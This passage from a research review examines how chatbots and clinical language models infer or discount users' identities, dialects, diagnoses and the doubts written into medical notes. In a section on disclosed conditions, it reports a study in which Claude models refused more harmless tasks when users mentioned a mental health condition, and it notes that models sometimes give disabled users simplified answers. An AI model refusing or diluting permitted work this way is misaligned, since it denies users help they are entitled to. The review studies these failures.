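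That objection is weaker against the clash experiment. A word-counting classifier trained on introductions would have had no examples mentioning miso soup, so it could not connect the soup with being Asian. The connection must come from the language model. The probe may detect a belief that *this user* is Asian, or only that the conversation has been about Asian food.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found a more serious weakness in probes of this type. They trained the probes on openly stated attributes, then tested them on real conversations in which models had to infer who the user was. They used multiple-choice questions to find out what the models had inferred. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 or more on stated attributes but only about 0.4 on inferred ones. The exact percentages from the clash conversations,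 where stated and inferred identities compete, therefore deserve some caution.

### Why the visible answers looked better

The models seldom named the stereotyped group when users asked directly about their own identity, and did so in at most 2% of answers when users had not stated an identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues had suspected that safety training would make models refuse such questions, and a refusal hides a model's assumption whether it is right or wrong. When a user's stated identity clashed with the stereotype, Gemma also became less likely to name the race the user had given.

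Indirect questions got around some of this reticence. When one simulated user talked about stereotypically Asian things and then asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama included Korean street food and K-pop. But the researchers scored such answers by looking for words that name a group, which the answers often lacked. Gemma's answers to indirect questions about age mentioned no age group more than half the time. If a model mistook a man for a woman and recommended different books as a result, this method would miss it unless the answer mentioned women.

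A model may also hold information about a user that it doesn't use, so researchers can alter its internal picture of the user to check whether the replies change. Neplenbroek and colleagues added the probe's weights for the stated group to the model's internal numbers, which made replies mention that group more often. When the added weights were too strong, the replies contained only the group's name. Holmov and colleagues found that changing a user's inferred income from middle to low led the model to suggest cheaper travel. In Llama 3.1 8B, their edits flipped 78% of the model's multiple-choice answers about the edited attribute, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. The edits also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes, so they were imprecise, but both studies show that the internal picture affects replies.

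The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), cues about a user's identity left the factual information inside Llama 3.3 70B largely intact but changed which answers it gave. A reassuring probe result therefore doesn't guarantee a good reply.

### Users who disclose a diagnosis or disability

People often tell a chatbot about a diagnosis because they want the advice to fit them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study of autistic workers in which an AI model was described as "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication. Models generally accept a user's statement "I am autistic", but they may then focus on the diagnosis and overlook the rest of what the user says.

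Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, generated 345,000 replies from six models released in 2024 and 2025. The simulated users asked for help choosing between two actions. In one scenario, colleagues invite the user for drinks after a draining day, and the user is torn between resting and getting to know the team. The researchers compared the advice with and without a sentence disclosing that the user is autistic.

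Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining such invitations 15.5% of the time when users did not disclose that they were autistic and 74.4% of the time when they did. Across the six models, disclosure made that advice about 2.4 times as likely. It also made most models more likely to advise users to skip a date, avoid a confrontation or stick with a favourite film. Disclosure made little difference in scenarios about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

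Wohn and colleagues tested whether the models' advice shifted because they replaced the user with a stereotype. They had other simulated users state the stereotyped trait directly, such as being introverted. If a model took "autistic" to mean simply "introverted", both statements should have shifted its advice most in the same scenarios. The match was reasonably good for some traits but poor overall, with average correlations between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. Some of the shift may be general caution towards anyone who mentions a diagnosis.

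It is also unclear how much the advice should have changed. Wohn and colleagues point out that ignoring the disclosure would be strange, since people mention autism so that it will make a difference. The 11 autistic adults they interviewed disagreed with one another. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, and said such advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Another was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". The experiment would be a better test of discounting if the users had also stated a clear wish, such as "I'd really like to go", because advice to stay at home would then be much harder to defend.

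Models can also become more likely to refuse unrelated tasks when users say they have a mental health condition. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models harmless versions of tasks from a misuse benchmark. Some prompts began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel, and some of those added "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the biography and 46.0% when the biography included the added sentence. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%.

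In both models, the details about films and travel accounted for more than half of the increase. Adding the sentence about mental health had a modest further effect, which was not statistically reliable in every model. When Yildirim tested three models with a physical disability or a chronic illness instead, the pattern did not consistently recur. Stigma could be the cause, but a model might equally be treating the user as vulnerable, or a safety filter might be reacting to a keyword. Whatever the cause, a user who mentioned the condition in passing would have no way of knowing that this was why they didn't get help.

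Models may instead give a simplified answer. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) calls the resulting burden an "inclusion tax" on disabled users, who must ask again for the full answer, hide their disability or accept the simpler version. As a workaround, one person interviewed by Wohn and colleagues suggested describing relevant traits without naming autism. Another advised asking every question twice, with and without the disclosure, and comparing the answers.

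## Same symptoms, different wording: dialect, language, style and gender

People with the same illness may describe it in tidy sentences, in capitals, or in Hindi spelled with Latin letters. To find out whether such differences affect a model's advice, researchers run matched-message experiments, in which they change one feature of a message, such as the dialect or the writer's gender, and compare the replies. The symptoms stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in the advice. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), for example, rewrites "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" in African American English as "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days."

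When a model's advice changes with the wording, chance might be the reason, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose a model changes its advice in 10 cases out of 100 when researchers resend the message, and in 17 when they add typos. The typos then account for only 7 of the changes. Even a change that isn't due to chance doesn't prove that the model doubted the patient. The model may have misread the message, guessed where the patient lives, or allowed for a real difference in the risk of disease.

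### Nine ways to rewrite a patient's message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, rewrote patients' messages in nine ways. They swapped the patient's gender or removed every sign of it, and made the wording more uncertain or more dramatic. They also added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put all the text in lower case or in capitals. Several of these changes represented groups of patients, with uncertain wording representing people with health anxiety, and typos and extra spaces representing people who know little English or are not used to computers.

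The messages came from 61 cancer cases and from 147 posts on a Reddit forum where people put health questions to doctors. Four models answered them, including GPT-4 and a smaller model built for medicine. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, whether it told them to see a clinician, and whether it recommended a test or other resource.

The models changed their advice on whether to manage at home about 7 percentage points more often after a rewrite than when they received the original again. Dramatic wording had the largest effect, at 13 points. Switches towards self-care rose by about 5 points, and switches that were wrong when judged against clinicians' answers rose by about 4. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage. In the paper,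 that range covers all changed answers, including switches towards more care.

After most rewrites, the models wrongly advised against seeing a clinician more often for women than for men. Their advice on managing at home changed more often for men, but they still wrongly told more women to stay at home. MIT News reports about 7 percent more errors for female patients, which is the paper's figure for messages with extra spaces. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed every mention of gender and sorted the patients by the gender each model guessed.

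The effect of extra spaces is hard to explain as disbelief. A doctor might take a melodramatic patient less seriously, but stray spaces don't suggest exaggeration. Gourabathina and colleagues call the problem "brittleness" and don't expect any particular change to recur reliably. Overall accuracy also stayed about the same, so fewer mistakes of other kinds must have offset the extra cases in which models wrongly recommended less care.

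In a separate test on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, seven of the changes did make the models' diagnoses less accurate, each by roughly 7 points. The loss was almost the same whether a model read the whole case at once (7.5 points) or learned about it over several turns of conversation (7.6).

### What physicians do with the same messages

A small model, Llama 3 8B, made the four rewrites involving gender or tone, and may have altered something a doctor would care about. One way to check is to have doctors judge both versions. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians on messages with and without changes to gender or tone. No physician saw two versions of the same case. They treated the majority view of three physicians on the original message as the right answer.

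On the original messages, GPT-4o scored 91.7%, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. With dramatic wording, GPT-4o's score fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. The researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and rewritten messages. On these cases, GPT-4o's score fell by an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewrite, Qwen's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The physicians' score hardly changed, partly because of how the cases were chosen.

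This time, most models advised unnecessary visits and tests more often than physicians did, and often more so after a rewrite. In the 2025 experiment, rewriting had led models to send more patients home. The two experiments used mostly different models and recorded the advice differently, and either difference could explain the reversal. But if models generally discounted what dramatic patients report, dramatic wording should have reduced the care they recommended in both experiments. Unstable judgement fits the results better than systematic doubt, though it can still lead a model to wrongly send a patient home.

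### African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken mostly by Black Americans. Some experiments measure how well models solve problems written in it, and others measure how models judge the people who use it. Only the second kind directly concerns credibility.

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 2,850 exam questions and 1,333 logic problems converted into African American English. All seven scored lower than on the originals. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science questions, but only from 63.8% to 62.0% on the logic problems. The models also used simpler language to explain their answers to the converted questions. Some of the drop may come from faulty conversion, since converting the questions back preserved the meaning only 93.7% of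 the time.

Exam questions about economics don't test whether a model believes a speaker, but a model that does worse on questions in a dialect may also misread a patient who writes in it. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models also became less accurate when researchers retold whole cases in patients' own voices, although none of the retellings stated the patient's race or income.

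*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites an experiment in which models read a criminal defendant's tweets and chose harsher sentences if the tweets were in African American English. This is evidence of prejudice against the speaker, which could well affect whether a model believes them, but the experiment didn't measure belief. The paper also cites a study that found no significant difference in the universities or places to live that models recommended to speakers of the dialect. Dialect bias grows when a model compares speakers directly, according to the title of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), so it may be weaker in a chatbot, which normally answers one user at a time.

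### Hindi in Latin letters

Many speakers of Indian languages type them in Latin letters, and researchers have used this habit to distinguish misreading a message from misjudging it. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health charity, whose users wrote 83% of their Hindi messages this way. The researchers had people label 3,153 messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell ("insufficient information"). Eight models then did the same task, and all did worse on messages in Latin letters than on those in native script, by up to 24 points for some combinations of model and language.

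Much of the damage came from models answering "insufficient information". The four best models gave this answer for 12.8% of non-emergencies in native script and 25.2% of those in Latin letters. For emergencies, the rate rose from 11.9% to 19.4%. The models dismissed fewer emergencies as harmless when the messages were in Latin letters, with that error falling from 21.2% to 15.3%. The pattern resembles what Arnold and colleagues called declining to assess, except that here the models set aside the message rather than the speaker.

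In one example, a user asked in Latin-letter Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month. GPT-4o labelled the message too vague, though it noted in its explanation that the message "appears to be a general inquiry". When another user asked much the same thing in Marathi script, GPT-4o correctly labelled it a non-emergency.

People who type in Latin letters may also have different problems to report. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues translated 453 English prompts into both scripts, and an average gap of 5.4 points remained. They then had another model read Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the prompts it got wrong and judge whether it had understood them. Qwen3-32B had understood 92% of these prompts in Latin-letter Hindi but only 31% in Telugu, so misreading explains most of the errors in Telugu but few of those in Hindi.

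Among prompts that the model apparently understood in both scripts, those in Latin letters still scored about 4 points lower. This remaining gap is the most likely to reflect discounting, because the model understood the report but still gave it the wrong weight. The gap is small, though, and the finding relies on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. Converting the charity's Latin-letter messages to native script raised the score of a larger model, Qwen3-80B, from 70.5 to 78.0, almost equal to its 78.2 on messages that users had typed in native script.

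### The same headache in six languages

A model can also understand a message perfectly and still draw a conclusion from the language it is written in. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), Wong gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a description of a 38-year-old with blurred vision, morning nausea, spots before the eyes and a two-week headache that painkillers don't relieve. Wong submitted the description 30 times in each of six languages and counted how often the model recommended the emergency room.

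| Language | Average severity (out of 10) | Emergency room, no location given | Emergency room, patient said to be in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 47% |

Gemini rated the Hindi and Japanese speakers' symptoms as slightly more severe than the English speaker's. If it had doubted those speakers, it should have rated their symptoms as milder. The ratings alone don't show that it believed them, since a model can acknowledge a report in words and then give advice that doesn't reflect it. Wong therefore ran further tests to find out why the advice differed.

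Wong had Gemini translate the Japanese description into English and assess the translation. Gemini recommended the emergency room in 37% of runs, close to the 30% for the original English, so the Japanese description still conveyed the symptoms. Wong also kept the message in English and added that the patient was in Tokyo or Mumbai. The rate fell from 30% to 7% for Tokyo and to 0% for Mumbai. Gemini apparently inferred the country from the language and followed what it took to be local practice, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. It never mentioned location in its explanations.

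This may be good advice for a Japanese speaker in Tokyo, but a Hindi speaker in San Francisco can get advice meant for India without knowing that the model has made any assumption. The model does not dispute the symptoms the user reports, but it assumes a location the user did not mention. Wong suggests that it should ask where the user is.

But location can't be the whole explanation. If language mattered only as a clue to the country, stating the country should have made the six rates equal, but they still ranged from 40% to 97%. The system prompt was also always in English, which may have affected the languages differently. And with only 30 runs, the rates could vary a lot by chance. When Wong gave Gemini almost the same English message in another test, it recommended the emergency room in 17% of runs instead of 30%.

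### Different diseases in women and men

That other test was about gender. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, used the same symptoms but changed the patient's stated age and gender, and tested three models. These are the shares of answers that recommended the emergency room, again out of 30 for each patient and model:

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
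|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

A general bias against women's reports would not easily explain the gap at age 25, because the models' average severity ratings differed little between patients and the gap was gone at 65. Still, the gap resembles the familiar pattern of doctors taking women's pain less seriously.

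Wong attributes the gap to differences in diagnosis. The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Possible causes include a tumour and idiopathic intracranial hypertension, in which the pressure rises for no known reason. That condition is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed it in every answer about a woman of 25 or 38, but in only 27% of answers about a man of 38. It never made that diagnosis for a 65-year-old of either sex.

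A model that accounts for real differences in risk is not discounting anyone's report, but the urgency of a case depends on more than which disease is most likely. If, hypothetically, 10% of men and 5% of women with these symptoms had a tumour, a doctor would still want to scan patients of either sex soon. Wong adds that the condition more common in women can itself cause permanent vision loss, so it is a poor reason to wait.

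The diagnosis doesn't fully explain the advice either. Claude diagnosed the same condition in 87% of the 38-year-old women and recommended the emergency room for all of them. Gemini mentioned a possible tumour or other mass in 87% of its answers about younger women but never recommended the emergency room for them. Wong didn't compare the models with doctors, so the test can't show whether the men or the women got the better advice. Many of the appointments that models recommended for women were urgent.

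Experiments on gender can also give different results depending on how researchers signal gender. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o sentences describing ADHD symptoms, based on Reddit posts, and told it to match each one with "women", "men" or "basketball", an option included to catch meaningless answers. Of the sentences about inattention that it matched with a gender, GPT-4o assigned 80% to women. When the options were male and female first names, it assigned 38% to a woman's name.

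Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the word "women" may trigger training against bias, which then overcorrects. But "women" always came before "men" in the list, while the man's name always came before the woman's, so GPT-4o may simply have favoured whichever came first. Either way, the experiment measures which gender a model associates with a symptom. Nobody in it asks for help, so it doesn't test whether the model would believe a woman who says she has that symptom.

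### Identical questions after different conversations

Kearney and colleagues used a design in which misreading and disease risk are less likely to explain different answers. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots and added the same new question to the end of each. The medical questions asked whether to seek help for a symptom, and a doctor confirmed that the answer should not depend on who was asking. Other questions covered legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright, so this isn't strictly a matched-message experiment.

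Llama 3 70B gave Black and white users significantly different answers to almost half of the medical questions. That share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. Both Llama and the other model, Qwen3 32B, tended to give non-white users advice to seek care *more* often than they gave it to white users, though they gave it less often to users of mixed ethnicity. Older users also got that advice less often.

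These results don't show a general distrust of minorities. They also provide limited evidence about African American English, because most of the Black participants came from Africa. The models may also have inferred where users lived, which is another possible cause of the results.

The questions about benefits come closer to testing for discounting. Each one included every fact needed to decide whether the user was eligible, and gender was irrelevant to the rules. Both models were still less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified, so something in the earlier conversation changed how the models assessed those facts. But other results favoured women. Llama recommended higher starting salaries to women than to men, and was more likely to tell women that the law supported them. The salary gaps were small, the largest being just over $400.

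### When a relative plays the symptoms down

A 2026 study tested triage by ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool, on a much wider range of illnesses. Researchers wrote 60 cases in 21 medical specialties and presented each one under 16 conditions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports no significant effect of the patient's race or sex across the 960 replies, but the results were too imprecise to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

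When family or friends minimised the symptoms, the odds that ChatGPT Health would change its advice in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high, with a plausible range from 3.7 to 36.6. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. This looks more like discounting than most of the effects of dialect or spelling, because the relative's remark directly challenges how serious the patient's condition is. A relative can have useful information, such as having seen the same symptoms pass last week, but a bare assurance that it's probably nothing should count for much less.

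### When users leave out what matters

All of these experiments begin with a message that already contains the main facts, but real users have to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested how well 1,298 people in the UK manage this. Each participant read a medical scenario, imagined being the patient, named the conditions they thought might be responsible and decided what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or their own knowledge.

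When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, which had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

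Some of this loss happened before the model made any suggestion. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, compared with about 95% when given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out some of the necessary information. The participants had the facts in front of them, but many did not know which ones a doctor would need.

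An even larger loss came afterwards, when participants left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. At this stage, the users gave too little weight to what the models told them, often with good reason.

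Wording mattered in the trial too. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed on the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues also report that answers could change dramatically when a user mentioned that a headache had developed "suddenly". A doctor would ask about this, because a severe headache that starts suddenly can be a sign of bleeding, but a patient may not realise that it matters.

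The missing details reflect a failure to elicit symptoms, since a model can't discount a symptom that nobody has mentioned. In 7 of the 16 conversations that began with too little information, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Testing with simulated patients can hide the problem of missing details. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users, the models scored better, and the results only weakly matched those from real people.

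## When medical notes already express doubt about the patient

A model that summarises medical records or advises a doctor may get the patient's account only from a note, and the note's writer may have expressed doubt about that account. In the 2018 experiment on sickle cell disease, such wording led junior doctors to choose weaker pain treatment. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, found that such wording influences models too.

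### Four patients and nine models

Huang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, wrote a neutral note about each of four patients. The first has sickle cell disease and severe pain, and much of his note comes from the 2018 experiment. The second has obesity and a painful knee. The third has cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and wants to be considered for a transplant. The fourth has widespread pain that he thinks is fibromyalgia, which no test can confirm.

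The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each note with loaded versions. Seven cast doubt on what the patient said, seven blamed him and seven maligned his character. These pairs come from the sickle cell notes:

| Type | Neutral note | Loaded note |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
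| Maligning | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |

Vital signs and test results are the same in both notes. But the wording about oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, differs in substance as well as tone, because one note says "sometimes" and the other says "frequently". A careful doctor might prescribe differently for those two patients. The wording that conveys doubt is a better test of tone alone, since both versions report the same pain score.

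Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, read the notes. Each note had 128 versions in which the patient's name, age, gender and race varied. The sickle cell patients were all Black, and their notes varied sexual orientation instead of race.

The models chose one of four treatments, and the researchers converted each choice into a score. For the painful knee, continuing the current plan scored 0, ordering an MRI scan or referring the patient to a surgeon scored 50, and doing both scored 100. The score measures how much care a model recommends. A lower score is not necessarily a worse decision, because some knees don't need a scan.

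The models also completed an existing ten-question scale that measures clinicians' attitudes to patients. Its questions cover how much clinicians like and respect the patient and how likely they think he is to exaggerate discomfort, abuse drugs or manipulate staff. It is unclear what a model's answer to "How much do you like this patient?" means, but the question about exaggeration is clearly about his credibility.

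### What the loaded language changed

All nine models tended to recommend less care after reading loaded notes. A single loaded sentence significantly lowered both treatment and attitude scores, and the scores fell further with four sentences and again with seven. Statistical significance is weak evidence of a large effect here, because nine models answering 128 versions of four notes give 4,608 answers for each kind and amount of loaded language, enough to detect even a small drop.

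Doubt on its own lowered treatment scores more than blame or maligning did, but it damaged attitudes the least, while blame damaged them the most. A developer who checked only whether a model stayed respectful towards patients could therefore miss the kind of language that most reduces their care.

Treatment scores fell most for the patient who thought he had fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest that models had less objective evidence to counter the doubt in his notes, since his scans and laboratory tests were normal. If so, notes that express doubt do the most harm when most of the evidence is the patient's own account. The sickle cell patient's treatment changed least, though his attitude scores fell most. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 reduced treatment the most, and GLM-5 the least.

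Loaded language had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main source of unequal care from AI is shifting from the patient's explicit identity to the wording of the notes. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because loaded language can take up most of a note while the patient's race takes up one word.

Doctors express doubt more often in notes about Black patients, so a model that ignored race would still tend to recommend less care for them. The average effect is probably small, since Beach's team found explicit doubt in 0.82% of notes, which can involve at most about 7% of the patients. But the doubt stays in those patients' records for every later reader.

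### Why reasoning and rewriting fell short

Huang and colleagues ran these tests with the models' reasoning off or at its minimum, so the results may overstate the effect on models that reason at length. They then turned reasoning up, but only for the model that had done worst on each condition. The extra reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Treatment scores still fell as loaded language increased, and when Gemini read the cirrhosis note, the extra reasoning gave almost no benefit at the highest doses of loaded language. Attitude scores hardly improved.

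This is probably because extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to consider the test results, but the model still starts from notes that express doubt about the patient. The prompt includes no warning that the wording might be unfair.

The researchers also had each of these models rewrite the note in neutral language before choosing a treatment. They defined doubt, blame and maligning for the model, and told it to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. This worked less well than reasoning. Huang and colleagues infer that models have trouble recognising the language that influences them.

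Another reason may be that even a perfect rewriter could not fully undo the first writer's choices about what to include. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient had difficulty getting to an appointment and couldn't collect a prescription because he has moved house and must push his wheelchair three blocks from the bus stop. The loaded note mentions the wheelchair, but separately from its statements that he "no-showed" and was "poorly compliant". A model could change "no-showed" to "missed his appointment", but it could not restore the explanation without breaking the rule against adding anything.

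### Software that detects loaded language

Other experiments support the idea that models have difficulty recognising such language. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) tested small Llama models on 3,643 clinical notes. The most accurate version, which was given examples, flagged 94.1% of the stigmatising notes but also 52.6% of the others. If one note in 100 were stigmatising, about 98% of its flags would be false alarms. Without examples, the smallest model flagged as few as 2% of the stigmatising notes. A small reasoning model did no better than the best Llama, reaching about 60% accuracy on a subset of the notes.

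Training a model for the task works much better, at least on notes like those it was trained on. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained a small medical model on excerpts from childbirth records at a New York hospital. On other excerpts from those records, it scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On discharge notes from a Boston hospital, it scored below 0.70. Landi and colleagues attribute the lower score to differences between specialties, since a word with a clinical meaning in one can be an insult in another.

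Detectors also do worse when the language they are meant to detect is rare. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama model trained to find stigmatising terms for addiction, such as "alcohol abuse". On notes from another health system, the model scored 0.98 when half of the notes contained such terms, but 0.76 on the full set, where only 0.72% did. When the researchers prompted it to explain 93 of its false alarms, it reversed its classification of 45. None of these three experiments used the large models that Huang and colleagues tested, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

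A detector can still be useful for research if its errors are similar across groups. In *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, Walker, Love and colleagues (2025) ran software on intensive-care notes from Boston to find sentences that express doubt about the patient. The software detects about 71% of such sentences. It flagged them 1.25 times as often in notes about men as in notes about women, and the difference between Black and White patients was too small to distinguish from chance. The rate for patients with opioid addiction was 3.8 times that for other patients. The study compared one characteristic at a time, so some of the gap between men and women could be due to addiction, which may be more common among the men.

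### Do AI drafts add doubt or remove it?

Many doctors now use software that records a consultation and drafts the note with AI. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of such drafts with the versions that clinicians finalised. The notes came from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine. The researchers searched for 251 terms from earlier lists of stigmatising language and found at least one in 21.4% of the drafted sections and 24.0% of the final ones.

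The list is too broad for these percentages to measure doubt. "Control" alone made up more than a third of the matches in the drafts, presumably often in phrases such as "blood pressure control". Counts of individual words are more informative. Clinicians added "states" 1,176 times and removed it 67 times, and they added "apparently", which was rare in the drafts, 853 times. These two words account for about three quarters of the net increase in listed terms. Clinicians rarely added more openly dismissive terms, such as "adamant" (12 times) and "poor historian" (11 times). They removed "believes" more often than they added it.

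The AI drafts contained fewer potential doubt markers than the notes clinicians signed, but these markers do not necessarily mean that a clinician disbelieved the patient. A doctor may write "patient states" to record where the information came from. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that doctors whose notes faced more legal and billing scrutiny spent more effort correcting drafts and restoring missing details. Lee and colleagues point out that medical writers have used "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years, and that doctors may choose such words to sound impartial.

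It is not known whether the drafting software itself adds or removes doubt. Finding out would require comparing the drafts with recordings of the consultations. Zhou and colleagues did not do this, and they had no notes written without AI to compare with the drafts. A draft with no doubt markers can still discount a patient's report by leaving it out. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review, cites a study in which drafting tools omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3% of the key clinical details that the researchers checked.

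### Could the doubt be justified?

A doctor who writes that a patient "insists" he is in pain may have watched him walk comfortably across the waiting room. A model that recommends less treatment after reading the note could be reasonably using evidence from someone who saw the patient.

The weight that doubt deserves depends on how much more often doctors doubt false reports than true ones. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 patients describe their pain accurately and 100 exaggerate, and that doctors express doubt about 4% of the accurate patients and 8% of the exaggerators. They would doubt 36 accurate patients and 8 exaggerators. A doubted patient would then have an 82% chance of being accurate, compared with 90% for all patients. The doubt would be slightly informative, but a model that withheld treatment from all 44 doubted patients would be wrong about 36 of them.

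Huang and colleagues' experiment can't show the real percentages, because its patients are invented, so nobody can check whether they exaggerated, and the researchers chose where to insert the doubt. The experiment shows that the wording changes the models' decisions, but not that the models should have ignored it. They had no information showing that the doubt was arbitrary, and in a real record it might not be.

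Some of the results are hard to defend as a use of evidence, however. The models recommended less treatment when notes contained maligning language, much of which has nothing to do with the illness. In the loaded sickle cell note, for example, the patient's girlfriend lies on the bed with her shoes on and asks for a bus token. The models also recommended less care as the number of loaded sentences rose, although the sentences all described the same visit. More doubting phrases may express firmer doubt, but they don't add separate observations of the patient.

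In real records, one staff member's doubt can likewise be repeated across notes. Walker and colleagues found that doubt markers clustered far more by patient than by the staff member who wrote the note. They suggest that staff share stereotypes and copy text from earlier notes, which makes a description hard to remove. The clustering could also arise because several people independently noticed that a patient's account was unreliable, especially in intensive care, where some patients are confused. A model reading the file would need some sign that the doubts were independent before treating five notes expressing doubt as stronger evidence than one.

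There is better evidence that some doubt has nothing to do with the patient's reliability. *Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) compared hospital patients just above and just below a body mass index of 30, the cutoff at which the record labels them obese. The two groups' health was much the same, yet the providers who used the most stigmatising language used more of it just above the cutoff, including language that undermined patients' credibility. Patients just above the cutoff also received fewer diagnostic tests and were more likely to die in hospital. Crossing the cutoff does not make people less truthful, so the extra doubt probably came from the label rather than from anything the patients said.

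Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that stigmatising language in medical notes made a model less accurate at predicting which patients would die, especially for Black patients. If such language mostly recorded sound judgements, it should have made the predictions more accurate. Predicting death is a different task from judging pain, and the language they studied included more than doubt. A model still has reason to take account of a specific observation, such as that the patient walked without difficulty, but much less reason to act on the word "insists".

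## What happens in deployed chatbots

In most experiments, researchers wrote or altered the users' messages. Companies that run chatbots see what people actually write, but they publish little about it. The public record consists mainly of product announcements, companies' instructions to their models, and users' complaints. In three well-documented cases, users objected that a company's chatbot had drawn conclusions about them that went beyond or contradicted what they had said.

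### "Stop. Take a breath."

In early 2026, users complained about the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI largely agreed in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its 3 March announcement of the next version. The company wrote that the older model could come across as overbearing or as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and that the new one would cut back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Hall reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'* that the formulaic replies had by then become a source of memes.

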